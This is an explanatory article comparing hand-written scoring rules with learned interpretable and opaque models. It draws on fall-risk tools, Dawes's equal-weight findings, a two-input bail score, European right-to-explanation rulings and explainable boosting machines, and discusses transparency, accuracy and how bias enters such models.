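# Hand-designed interpretable models versus learned models: transparency, accuracy and bias correction

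## Hand-written, readable and opaque models

Hospitals, lenders, courts and tax offices use formal models to make many of their decisions. These models take facts about a person and return a score, a category or a sum of money. People can write a model by hand, as a checklist or a computer program, or have an algorithm learn it from records of past cases. Some models fit on a sheet of paper, while others are so large that even their builders cannot trace how they produce an answer. Researchers and officials disagree about which kind to use for decisions that affect people's lives, how much accuracy a model loses when people must be able to read it, and whether reading it helps anyone find and correct bias.

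A decision on a hospital ward illustrates the options. Some patients are likely to fall, the ward can spare one nurse to prevent falls, and someone has to decide which patients get that nurse's time.

### One decision, three models

A points score adds a few whole-number points and compares the total with a threshold. Peninsula Health's *Falls Risk Assessment Tool*, which a fall-prevention team in Victoria, Australia, developed in 1999, has four scoring lines. An invented patient would score as follows:

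| Line | Range of points | The patient | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent falls | 2 (none in a year) to 8 (fell in the last three months as an inpatient) | Fell at home two months ago | 6 |
| Medications | 1 (none of the listed kinds) to 4 (more than two) | Takes a sedative and a diuretic | 3 |
| Psychological state | 1 to 4 | Mildly anxious | 2 |
| Cognitive status | 1 to 4 | 6 out of 10 on a short mental test | 3 |

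Her total is 14, which is medium risk (12 to 15). A fall alert starts at high risk, 16 or more, so the spare nurse probably goes to someone else. A fall on the ward would raise her first line from 6 to 8 and her total to 16. Stopping both drugs would lower her total only to 12, which is still medium risk. Dizziness would make her high risk whatever her total. Anyone can work this out with a pencil. Whole-number points matter because they let clinicians do the sum in their heads at the bedside, as *Joint Score-Threshold Optimization for Interpretable Risk Assessment* (Ganjkhanloo, Springer and colleagues, 2025) explains.

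A hospital with good records could instead fit an additive model, which sums one curve per input, so anyone can plot how much age, for example, adds to the risk. Each input is a *feature*. The recorded outcome the model should predict, here whether the patient fell, is the *label*. In *training*, an algorithm adjusts the curves until the predictions match the labels of past patients as closely as it can.

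A large neural network can start from the same features and labels, but it passes the features through layers of arithmetic with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, hardly any of which means anything alone. *Explainable SHAP-space fall risk profiling from electronic health records* (Schulte-Althoff, Krappen and colleagues, 2026) compares a neural network with several other models trained on records from the Charité hospital in Berlin. It uses AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who fell above a random patient who did not (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The network reached 0.88, logistic regression, which is little more than a weighted sum of the features, reached 0.90, and an ensemble that pools the outputs of many models reached 0.95. These figures draw on records from the whole stay. With records from only the first 24 hours, which are closer to what staff know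 when they assign a nurse, the AUC was 0.80.

Nobody can follow that ensemble from input to output. Schulte-Althoff and colleagues therefore computed *post hoc explanations*, which are simplified accounts, made afterwards, of what an opaque model did. Their method, SHAP, splits each prediction into one positive or negative contribution per feature. They used it to identify, for example, a group of patients whose high predicted risk came mostly from rehabilitation orders, CT scans and complex treatment. However, as Weld and Bansal (2018) note in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, such an explanation inherently differs from how the system operates, so a user cannot easily tell whether it has left out something important.

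### Who produced the logic, and whether anyone can follow it

The ward's options might suggest that people write simple models and algorithms produce tangled ones. But authorship and readability are separate questions. A *hand-written model* is a decision procedure whose rules or weights people chose and wrote down. In a *learned model*, an algorithm fitted them to data. A *readable model*, written or learned, is one whose full logic a person can follow from input to output; the research literature says "inherently interpretable". An *opaque model*, or black box, is too large or tangled to follow, or its owner keeps it secret. All four combinations exist:

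| | Readable | Opaque |
|---|---|---|
| **Hand-written** | The four-line fall score; the French family benefits rules in about 1,500 lines | The French income tax program, about 92,000 lines |
| **Learned** | A fall score with refitted points; a small additive model | A neural network; the Berlin ensemble |

The two French programs are hand-written and calculate sums of money from legislation. *Catala* (2021), a paper on a programming language for law, presents the whole family benefits computation in roughly 1,500 lines, including the text of the law. At that size people can check one version against another, and the project found a discrepancy between its program and OpenFisca's code for the same benefits.

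People wrote every line of the French income tax program, for a purpose everyone understands, but it was still opaque to three specialists in programming languages until they had reverse-engineered it. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko, 2020) describes the program's 48 files of rules, written in M, a language that the tax authority designed for itself in 1990. A box that a taxpayer leaves blank has an undefined value in M, and a condition that rests on an undefined value makes the whole expression undefined. The code therefore contains many additions of zero, which look pointless but turn blanks into ordinary numbers. Merigoux and colleagues needed more than a year to work out what the language meant.

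One learned model that the ward could read is a refitted version of the Johns Hopkins fall score. The original score has 18 yes-or-no items, and its makers wrote it by hand. According to *Transcultural adaptation of the Johns Hopkins Fall Risk Assessment Tool*, they started from existing tools and the evidence on risk factors, and a consensus group then adjusted the scoring. In *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment*, Ganjkhanloo, Springer and colleagues (2025) kept the items and thresholds but had an algorithm refit the points, with the constraints that no item could subtract points and that taking two risky drugs could never count for less than taking one. On the same 18 items, the hand-written points had an AUC of 0.86, the refitted points 0.90, and XGBoost, an opaque learned model that combines many decision trees, 0.93.

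They also ran SHAP on XGBoost under several definitions of a high-risk patient. One item, needing help to move, accounted for 11 to 35 percent of total SHAP importance, depending on the definition. No item in the refitted score changed by more than three points. The team retrained XGBoost for each definition, so the variation in SHAP importance may reflect real changes in the model. Either way, a nurse reading the explanations would find them inconsistent.

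A model can be partly hand-written and partly learned. The Johns Hopkins refit is a learned model within a structure that people designed. Data also shaped the Peninsula Health score, although it looks purely hand-written. *Four-item fall risk screening tool for subacute and residential aged care* (Stapleton, Hough and colleagues, 2009) reports that experts drafted nine items, tested them on 291 people and kept the four that best predicted falls.

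### From expert systems to learned models

Computer scientists tried writing the logic by hand on a large scale well before they had the data to learn it. In the 1970s and 1980s they built *expert systems*, programs that stored a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. R1, later renamed XCON, configured computer systems for the manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation. The first version delivered to the company had about 750 rules. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that after seven years it had 6,200, about half of which changed every year. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but engineers found it harder and harder to modify. According to Wright (1993), the work of keeping the rules current, consistent and valid was the most serious drawback to emerge after the program went into use in 1981.

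With learned models, developers no longer had to interview specialists and write down what they knew, provided that someone had recorded enough past cases and their outcomes. Hospitals kept using hand-written points scores, however, and many of the common ones are still based more on clinical reasoning than on data.

### Simulating a model and understanding its parts

An engineer at Digital could read any one XCON rule and still have little idea what 6,200 of them would do together. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, names these two kinds of understanding. A model has *simulatability* if a person can take the inputs and the model's numbers and work through every calculation to the prediction in reasonable time. It has *decomposability* if each input, number and calculation makes intuitive sense on its own.

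The four-line fall score meets both criteria, but a model from Singapore meets at most one. In *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Machine Learning Model*, Mordiffi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained this model as a weighted sum of 325 features, nearly all of them diagnoses and drugs. A clinician can look up any weight and see whether it raises or lowers the predicted risk; fainting and head injuries have the largest weights. Nobody could hold all 325 in mind, but most of the features are zero for a given patient, so the sum is fairly short. Lipton makes a related point that a single case can take a short path through a decision tree even when the tree is huge.

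Understanding a model's parts can also be less useful than it appears. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk might give vaccination a positive or negative weight depending on whether the model also includes old age and infancy. Mordiffi and colleagues concede the same weakness in their model. Its features overlap, so single weights are unstable and a reader should not take them as separate causes. Weld and Bansal would accept a more practical test, whether a user can predict how a change in one feature will change the output. A user can do this with a weighted sum even when it has thousands of features.

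Lipton concludes that no type of model is readable by nature, and that a long enough rule list or deep enough tree is less transparent than a compact neural network. That seems right, so a claim that a model is readable should specify the model's size. The best-known additive model in Weld and Bansal's survey has 56 components. A doctor can inspect any of them, but few doctors could work out the full model's prediction in their heads.

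### Four kinds of openness

People who call for a transparent model may mean one with published code, readable logic, known training data or known results. A model can have one of these and lack the rest.

After repeated freedom-of-information requests, the French tax authority published most of its rules in M. It held back 35,000 lines of a second program that ran those rules, and data needed to reproduce a tax bill. Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017) observe in *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?* that a system can be opaque because its owner will not show how it works, or because seeing its workings gives no insight. Publication removes only the first kind of opacity. The Charité's ensemble would still be opaque if it were released, because readers would see only a very large file of numbers.

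For the Singapore model, by contrast, Mordiffi and colleagues describe the weights and how they chose the features, but the patient records are on a secure hospital network. Outsiders can therefore question a weight but cannot check whether the records support it.

A model's results can be checked even when its logic can't be read. Mordiffi and colleagues tested their learned model on 163 patients who later fell and 815 who did not, and compared it with the four questions that the hospital's nurses already used, on confusion, dizziness, toileting and mobility. The nurses' questions caught 95 of the 163 falls and raised 224 false alarms, while the model caught 76 and raised 111. Such counts can be broken down by sex, age or ethnicity for an *outcome audit*, which tests a model by comparing its decisions and errors across groups.

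### Where bias can enter

*Group bias* is a systematic difference in how a model treats members of different groups, or in the errors it makes about them. It can come from the rule, the data and label, or how people use the output.

People set the rules in a hand-written score. The Johns Hopkins score gives 3 points to patients aged 80 and over, while the refit gave them 1.4. If the refit is right, the original score gave too much weight to age. People still choose which features a learned model can use. Ganjkhanloo and colleagues made race available to the algorithm in an extended version of their score, and it gave Black patients 0.1 of about 57 possible points.

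A model can still use information about a group that has been left out of its features, because another feature may be a *proxy*, which carries information about group membership without naming it. Deleting sex from the Singapore model, for example, would leave a feature for operations on the male genitals. Features can stand in for other missing information too. Laxatives have large weights in the same model, and Mordiffi and colleagues suspect that they stand in for toileting problems, which the model does not record directly.

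Problems with labels are harder to see. Only 498 of some 54,000 stays in the Johns Hopkins data included a fall, and staff had been working to prevent falls among the patients most at risk. Ganjkhanloo and colleagues therefore labelled stays by the care patients received. High risk meant at least six intensive preventive measures in each three-day window for half the stay or longer, and low risk meant no more than one. This labelled 108 of the 498 stays with a fall as low risk. A previous fall was worth 5 points in the hand-written score but zero in the refit. The zero shows that past falls add little to a forecast of which patients nurses will guard closely, not that they fail to predict future falls. The nurses were also filling in the old score on every shift while they made those choices.

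The Singapore team took its labels from incident reports, which depend on staff choosing to file them. Toyabe (2015), in *Characteristics of Inpatient Falls not Reported in an Incident Reporting System*, searched three months of medical charts at a Japanese hospital and found 164 falls, 41 of which had not been reported. The unreported falls included 28 of the 42 by men and 13 of the 122 by women. A model trained on those reports would learn that men account for 11 percent of falls, when their share in the charts was 26 percent. The size of this gap is somewhat doubtful, because 13 of the 14 reported falls by men involved patients with disorders of the male reproductive system, which leaves only one reported fall among all the other men in an 825-bed hospital. Still, Toyabe cites earlier studies that found a similar overall rate of missing reports.

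People also decide how to act on the model's prediction. If the Berlin hospital sent an alert only when predicted risk passed 50 percent, it would flag about 16 percent of the patients who fall. With the cut-off at 8 percent, it would flag 67 percent, and staff would review about six patients for each one who fell. An alert does not always benefit the patient. The intensive measures at Johns Hopkins include more frequent rounds, help from a physiotherapist, bed alarms and physical restraints, and a group that the model flags too often will get more of all of them.

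## The case for writing the logic by hand

Bias can enter a model through the choice of a rule, label or cut-off. Supporters of hand-written models want a person to make those choices knowingly and answer for them. Whoever drafts a fall score can explain why a recent fall is worth up to 8 points and anxiety at most 4, and a colleague who finds the reason weak can object before any patient gets a score. When an algorithm fits the points, the only reason anyone can give for a number is that it matched the labels of past patients, which at Johns Hopkins recorded what nurses had chosen to do.

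Writing the logic by hand also brings value judgments into the open. Robyn Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) describes a dispute in Denver. In 1974 the city's police wanted hollow-point bullets, which they expected to stop an armed person more reliably. The American Civil Liberties Union and others objected that such bullets caused far worse injuries. Both sides brought in ballistics experts and argued about particular bullets. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, settled the dispute by separating the question of what a bullet should achieve from the question of how each bullet performed. The policymakers wanted a bullet that would stop someone from firing back, avoid serious injury and spare bystanders. Ballistics experts rated each bullet on each aim, without deciding how much any aim mattered. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so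 Hammond and Adelman weighted the aims equally. The bullet with the highest total stopped people more reliably than the one in use and was less likely to injure them, and the city council and the other parties accepted it. The exact weights mattered little, since any weighting would have picked one of only eight bullets.

A designer who writes the rules needs no labels, which helps when nobody has recorded the outcome that matters. Dawes's example is a graduate school that wants students who will flourish in their profession. The school has no measure of flourishing, and even with one it would have to wait at least 20 years for the results. But it knows that applicants with higher test scores, better grades and good references are more likely to flourish, so it can add up those measures now. A hand-written model also doesn't have to copy past decisions, so it repeats a committee's old habits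 only if the designer includes them.

When a line is wrong, the designer can change it without retraining anything. *EVOTER* (Shahrzad, Hodjat and Miikkulainen, 2022) makes a similar point about if-then rules that an algorithm evolves from data, which people may be able to edit directly to remove a bias or add a constraint. So readable models in general have this advantage. It shrinks as a model grows, as the engineers who maintained XCON's 6,200 rules found.

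Finally, when a rule is written by hand, a clerk can tell a person which rule decided her case. But if a clear rule predicts badly, courts using it would still jail the wrong people, and hospitals would leave the wrong patients unmonitored. The case for writing rules by hand therefore depends heavily on how well rough, human-chosen weights predict.

### Why rough weights predict well

Dawes calls a linear model, or weighted sum, *proper* if its weights are chosen to fit the outcome as closely as possible, and *improper* if they come from anywhere else, such as intuition, setting them all equal, or chance. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies in which proper models predicted better than trained professionals. Dawes argued that improper models usually do too.

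Dawes ran one test in his own department at the University of Oregon. In 1969 its faculty rated 111 graduate students on a five-point scale. He tried to predict the ratings from what the department had known at admission: each student's Graduate Record Examination (GRE) score, grade point average (GPA) and the selectivity of their college. He measured success by correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The admissions committee's own ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the later faculty ratings, although only 23 students had committee ratings on a comparable scale. Weights fitted to half the students and tested on the others reached 0.38, and equal weights reached 0.48.

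Dawes mentions two applicants whom a committee would struggle to compare. One has a GRE of 750 and a GPA of 3.3, and the other has 680 and 3.7. Adding the raw numbers would be nonsense, because the GRE would swamp everything else. Dawes first standardizes each input, which means measuring how far it lies from the average in units of its typical spread. For a sketch, it is enough to place each number within the range he gives for serious applicants, 500 to 800 for the GRE and 3.0 to 4.0 for the GPA:

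| | GRE | GPA | Equal-weight total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First applicant | 750 becomes 0.83 | 3.3 becomes 0.30 | 1.13 |
| Second applicant | 680 becomes 0.60 | 3.7 becomes 0.70 | 1.30 |

The second applicant scores higher. If a professor weights the GRE 1.5 times as much as the GPA, the second applicant still leads, 1.60 to 1.55. The first applicant scores higher only if the GRE counts for more than about 1.7 times as much as the GPA.

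This insensitivity is general, and Dawes describes the best weights as sitting on a "flat maximum". Suppose two people disagree sharply about how to weight two uncorrelated, standardized inputs, X and Y, so one uses X + 2Y and the other uses 2X + Y. The covariance of the two sums is 1×2 + 2×1 = 4, and each sum has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5, so their correlation is 4/5, or 0.80. If X and Y have a correlation of 0.5, as good grades and good test scores might, the correlation between the sums rises to 0.93. People who agree on the inputs and their direction will therefore produce similar rankings even if they disagree about the weights.

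Adding inputs helps because what they have in common builds up while their separate errors partly cancel. Suppose each of three inputs has a correlation of 0.3 with the outcome and 0.2 with each of the others. Their equal-weight sum then correlates with the outcome at 0.9/√4.2, or about 0.44, compared with 0.3 for any single input.

Fitted weights always beat equal weights on the data used to fit them. But with few cases, the algorithm also fits chance patterns in the sample. Dawes reports that fitted weights need 15 or 20 cases per input before they beat equal weights on new cases.

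Experts contribute by knowing what to look for, even when they can't combine what they see into an accurate overall judgment. Dawes cites a study by Einhorn in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded the features they saw, and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients survived, but a regression on the features the doctors had coded did predict survival.

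Dawes compares the methods on five tasks. In the first, 29 clinical psychologists used 11 personality-test scores to judge whether each of 861 patients was neurotic or psychotic. In the next two, groups of graduate students used 10 inputs to predict the grades of the same 90 students at the University of Illinois. The fourth is the Oregon test. In the fifth, people estimated the values that experimenters had assigned to ellipses using a formula.

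| Task | Human judges | Model of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Value of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

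The "model of the judges" is a weighted sum fitted to the judges' own predictions, not to the real outcomes. It applies a judge's policy more consistently than the judge does, and it beat the judges on all five tasks. Equal weights also beat the judges on all five, by a larger margin. Dawes and a colleague then drew random weights 10,000 times per task, keeping only the direction of each input, and these did about as well overall as the model of the judges. Once experts have chosen the inputs and their directions, their opinions about exact weights seem to add very little.

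Averages could hide a few excellent judges, so Dawes also looked at individuals. Five of the 29 psychologists beat equal weights, and none beat the fitted model. He found one published case in which people outperformed models of their own judgments. Forty-three loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, and were right 74 percent of the time on average, against 72 percent for their models. A reanalysis with rescaled inputs reversed the result for most officers, and the ratio of assets to liabilities alone was right 80 percent of the time.

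The philosophers Bishop and Trout conclude that experts should sometimes hand their cases to a formula that a bright eight-year-old could work out. That advice compares formulas with unaided judgment, and the evidence for hand-written weights over fitted models is more limited. Dawes's result supports hand-written weights most where data are scarce. Equal weights predicted better than fitted ones in three of the four available comparisons, but they did clearly worse on the psychiatric data, which had about 78 patients per input, compared with nine students per input in the Illinois data. A hospital with 54,000 recorded stays is like the psychiatric case in having many records per input, and the Johns Hopkins refit did improve on the hand-written points.

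None of these models predicts students' careers well. A dean told Dawes that a correlation of 0.4 was not much better than the committee's 0.2, since "twice nothing is nothing." Dawes replied that explaining 16 percent of the variation is better than explaining 4 percent, and that nobody had shown that the remaining 84 percent could be predicted.

### Two inputs for a bail decision

In *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017) tested a points score with very few inputs on far more data than Dawes had. After an arrest in the United States, a judge may release the defendant until trial or require bail, which often means jail for those who cannot pay. In the jurisdiction they studied, the legal question was whether the defendant would return to court. Their data covered 165,000 nonviolent-offense cases from one large city, with 64 features for each case.

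They divided the cases into three parts and used one to build the score. They fitted a regression that predicted missed court dates from age and past missed dates alone, scaled the weights so that the largest was 10, and rounded them:

| Age | Points | Past missed court dates | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 8 | None | 0 |
| 21–25 | 6 | One | 6 |
| 26–30 | 4 | Two | 8 |
| 31–50 | 2 | Three | 9 |
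| 51 or over | 0 | Four or more | 10 |

Under the rule examined most closely, the court releases anyone with fewer than 10.5 points. A 28-year-old who has missed one court date has 10 points and is released, while a 24-year-old with the same record has 12 and needs bail. The table also shows that nobody over 50 can score more than 10, so the court would release them however many dates they had missed, a policy that some people would dispute.

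Testing such a rule on old cases is difficult because nobody knows whether a defendant whom the judge did not release would have returned to court. Jung and colleagues used the real outcome when the rule agreed with the judge, and otherwise used a prediction from a separate model trained on the second part of the data. On the third part, they estimated that the rule would release 84 percent of defendants, compared with the judges' 69 percent, while the share who missed court would rise only from 13.3 to 13.6 percent. A random forest, which pools many decision trees and here used every feature except race, did almost exactly as well as the two-input score.

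These estimates would be too optimistic if judges were detaining people for good reasons that the records omit. Jung and colleagues tested for this by assuming a hidden trait that doubled or halved both the odds of release and the odds of missing court. This usually changed the estimated rate of missed dates by about half a percentage point, and a trait with a threefold effect changed it by about one point. The judges also varied widely, with some releasing over 90 percent of defendants and others about half, so much of the gain probably comes from treating similar defendants alike.

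An algorithm chose these points, so the score is a learned model, though a readable one, and it supports writing the logic by hand only indirectly. If a score can discard 62 features and round its weights with almost no loss of performance, a lawyer's rough guess at the points might not do much worse. But bail seems to have been a favorable case for simple scores. On 22 public datasets, from credit approval to heart disease, scores with five features and whole-number weights from −3 to 3 averaged an AUC of 0.87, matching ordinary regression on all the features but falling short of the random forest's 0.92.

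Jung and colleagues explain the small losses in accuracy by treating simplification as random noise added to a good score. Noise reverses the order of two people mainly when their scores were already close. If the scores in each outcome group follow a bell curve, noise with half the variance of those scores lowers an AUC of 0.90 to about 0.85.

### Drafting, testing and revising a score

These results suggest how to draft a score without data. The designers list inputs they have reason to think matter, code each one so that a higher value always means more risk, assign points, and choose a threshold. The choice of threshold is a policy decision. In bail, a lower threshold would lead to more detentions and fewer missed court dates, and calculation can't determine how many detentions are justified to prevent one missed date.

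The Johns Hopkins fall score sets its threshold for moderate risk at 6 points and for high risk at above 13. Ganjkhanloo and colleagues tested the score against the care that patients received. Clinical experts first marked 12 of the 30 preventive measures that nurses can record as suitable only for high-risk patients. A threshold of 6 caught 95 percent of the stays labeled high-risk based on those 12 measures, but it also flagged 46 percent of the low-risk ones.

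The team designed the refit to leave the nurses' routine unchanged. The extended version, which added 22 facts from the health record, such as mobility scores and the patient's department, caught the same 95 percent and flagged 33 percent of low-risk stays. The team estimated that better scoring would protect 35 more high-risk patients a week across the health system. Revising a score this way makes it partly learned, but a score that nobody had checked against data would be hard to defend.

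### Tacit knowledge, prejudice and gaming

Experts can't always state what they know, a difficulty called the *knowledge bottleneck*. In the 1970s, the builders of MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on antibiotics, had to draw its several hundred if-then rules out of specialists in interviews.

Dawes's findings suggest a partial answer, which is to ask experts only to name the inputs and say whether each one raises or lowers the outcome. This can work well even when the true formula is not a simple sum. In the ellipse experiment, the experimenters calculated each value by multiplying an ellipse's size, eccentricity and grayness together in pairs and adding the products. An equal-weight sum of the three properties still had a correlation of 0.97 with those values.

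The reply works only if increasing an input always moves the prediction in the same direction, whatever the other inputs are. It fails for a drug that protects young patients and harms old ones, unless someone thinks to write a separate line for age. It also fails when experts cannot name the inputs. Few people can list the measurements they use to recognize a face, a difficulty that AI systems written in plain code would have to overcome.

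Weights chosen by hand can also encode the writer's prejudice. In the 1980s, an admissions program at St George's, a London medical school, took points off women and applicants with non-European names. Defenders of written rules rightly answer that people can find and remove a written deduction, but finding it doesn't ensure its removal. Doctors could read the race adjustment in a standard kidney formula for years before professional bodies dropped it.

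Dawes would add that the usual alternative is worse. He once heard an applicant to a Californian university complain that the psychology department had rejected her on mere numbers, without an interview. He thought it conceited to suppose that half an hour's conversation reveals more than three and a half years of grades. When a committee admits someone with a low score because of a special talent, it also turns away someone with a higher score, who might have had an equal talent that nobody looked for. This is a good argument against interviews, but it gives a rejected applicant no reason to accept a prejudiced formula.

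The remaining worry is that people will game a rule once they can read it. Jung and colleagues assume in a footnote that the rule does not change who comes before the court. This looks fairly safe for their score, because defendants cannot change their age, and a defendant who lowers his score by turning up to court is doing what the court wants. A score that relied on a declared address or a self-reported job would be much easier to cheat. When choosing inputs, a designer can consider whether people could change them without changing what they measure.

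Germany has begun a large test of disclosure. SCHUFA, its main credit bureau, holds data on about 68 million people, nearly the whole adult population. According to *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* (Fiedler, 2026), it is replacing its old base score with one that consumers can calculate themselves. SCHUFA describes a scale of 100 to 999 points, based on twelve criteria, with the same score shown to consumers and companies. Its partner's app also offers tips for improving a credit rating. Such tips can teach people to be more reliable borrowers or only to appear more reliable. In June, the consumer federation vzbv was still collecting complaints about how transparent and understandable the new scoring is (*Der neue SCHUFA-Score*, 2026).

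### What a person may demand to know

European law gives people some right to know the reasons for an automated decision. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her unlikely to pay reliably. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet cited trade secrecy. It told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the score it disclosed showed very good credit.

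Dawes recommends equal weighting, but here the phrase did not explain the refusal. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that CK had not received meaningful information. The city of Vienna declined to enforce that ruling, and she went back to court. A court-appointed expert said she should get the formula, her value on each factor, the intervals within which different data earned the same value, and a list of other scores from the surrounding year for comparison.

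In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice recognized a genuine right to an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law (judgment reproduced in the legal database BAILII). A company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to reach a decision, concisely and clearly enough for the person affected to understand and contest it. "The mere communication of a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm" does not meet that standard, and neither does a detailed account of every step. It might be enough to tell the person how far different data about her would have changed the result.

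A company that believes its explanation would expose a trade secret must show the material to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), national law may not automatically rule out access whenever a trade secret is at stake. Companies that tell people too little can be fined heavily. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports a fine that was partly for giving insufficient information about profiling.

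A short written rule makes it easy to comply with the judgment. A court using Jung and colleagues' table could tell the 24-year-old that he scored 12, that 6 of those points came from one missed court date, and that he would have been released without them. But the judgment does not require a readable model. A lender with an opaque model could comply by changing the inputs and reporting which changes alter the answer. And someone who wrote 92,000 lines of tax rules by hand could not comply just by sending them to the taxpayer.

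German courts are working out how much detail people can demand about their credit scores. Four people had asked SCHUFA to explain their scores, and the Higher Regional Court in Dresden ruled at least partly for them in 2025. On October 21, 2026, the Federal Court of Justice set those rulings aside and sent the cases back, as ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reported. SCHUFA had won its appeals, but much in the written reasons went against it, according to *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026). When a bank's or shop's choice to accept or refuse a customer turned on the score, SCHUFA has to tell that customer what rating it gave each type of data and how much each rating counted relative to the others. It cannot refuse merely by calling the method a business secret. The Dresden court must now establish whether each score really decided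 the outcome.

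## The case for learning a model that people can read

When a court orders a credit bureau to explain a score, the explanation is of little use unless it describes what the model did. A short hand-written scoring system makes that easy, but its points come from someone's judgment, and an algorithm tends to choose better points when there are plenty of records. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, and Rich Caruana, a researcher at Microsoft, think a model can be both readable and accurate. They use an algorithm to fit the numbers to the data, but restrict the form of the model beforehand so that people can read the result.

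Rudin made the argument in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She objects to the common practice of training an opaque model and relying on post hoc explanations of it. Her argument runs roughly like this:

1. When a decision can seriously harm someone, people need to know how the model reached it.
2. An explanation of an opaque model is an approximation, so it will sometimes misdescribe the model.
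3. If the data are a table of meaningful features, a readable model can usually predict about as well as an opaque one.
4. Developers should therefore use the readable model, which needs no separate explanation.

### What goes wrong with explanations

The second premise, in Rudin's words, is that "explanations must be wrong." If an explanation matched the opaque model in every case, a hospital could use it instead of the model. A simpler explanation must therefore disagree with the model in some cases. In her example, an explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and she concludes that nobody can trust either the explanation or the model.

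This is an argument against explanations that try to stand in for the whole model, but not against more modest statements. For example, "You would have got the loan with €2,000 less debt" is incomplete, but it can be exactly true of a neural network with a million adjustable numbers, and the lender can check it by running the network again. A lender can also run the model and the explanation on the same applicant and see whether they agree.

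Rudin's more damaging point is that an explanation can match a model's outputs and still be wrong about how the model produced them. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary model that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in it even after allowing for age and criminal history, and claimed that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, so a linear approximation could depend on race just because race is correlated with age and criminal history, even if COMPAS never uses race. She prefers to call such approximations "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

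Other explanations are accurate but leave out too much. A *saliency map* highlights the parts of an image that most affected a classifier's answer. Rudin gives the example of a dog photograph for which the "Siberian husky" map looks essentially the same as the "transverse flute" map. The maps show which pixels mattered, but not how the network used them.

Rudin also describes two practical problems with COMPAS. It ignores the seriousness of the current charge, so judges are supposed to allow for that themselves, and she suspects that many don't know this. It also needs more than 130 entries for each person. If staff mistype 1 percent of them, more than half of all forms will contain a mistake (about 73 percent, assuming exactly 130 entries and independent mistakes). These are good objections to COMPAS but not really to opaque learned models, because publishing the formula would solve the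 first problem, and a readable questionnaire with 130 questions would still have the second.

The third premise matters most, because many people would accept imperfect explanations if opaque models predicted much better. Rudin reports that when she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. Her team gained far more by reading its models, noticing problems in the data and fixing them. She also describes a three-rule model that predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. An algorithm called CORELS learned the rules from data. The model predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, or has more than three priors. Anyone can see that the first rule uses sex, and can object to it.

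Rudin admits that some high-stakes problem might need a fully opaque model, but says she has never come across such a problem. Bektaş and Gönen (2025), in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, agree with her about medicine, though they warn that simple scoring systems may not be accurate enough on complex data such as genomes. A designer who accepts Rudin's argument therefore needs methods more flexible than a checklist.

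### How an explainable boosting machine learns

The *explainable boosting machine* (EBM) is the best-known learned additive model, and Amsterdam later used one in its welfare pilot. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, give its formula:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

For a yes-or-no outcome, E[y] is the predicted probability. The baseline β₀ is the same for everyone. Each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface for a pair of features whose effects depend on each other. The function g converts the probability to *log odds*, a scale on which contributions add up. Zero on this scale is a probability of 50 percent, and each additional point multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

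*Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (Nori, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) describes how the algorithm learns the curves. It first sorts the values of each numeric feature into bins that hold roughly equal numbers of people, and sets every curve to zero. Then it grows a very small decision tree that can use only the first feature. The tree divides the bins into a few groups, for example three age ranges, and finds the model's average remaining error in each group. The algorithm adds a small fraction of each group's average, such as 1 percent, to the curve. It then recalculates the errors and does the same for the next feature. It cycles through all the features hundreds or thousands of times.

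Suppose the model predicts length of stay, and patients over 80 stay two days longer than it predicts. The first visit to the age feature raises their part of the curve by 1 percent of that gap, or 0.02 days, and each later visit raises it by 1 percent of the gap that remains. If no other feature accounts for the gap, 300 visits will close about 95 percent of it.

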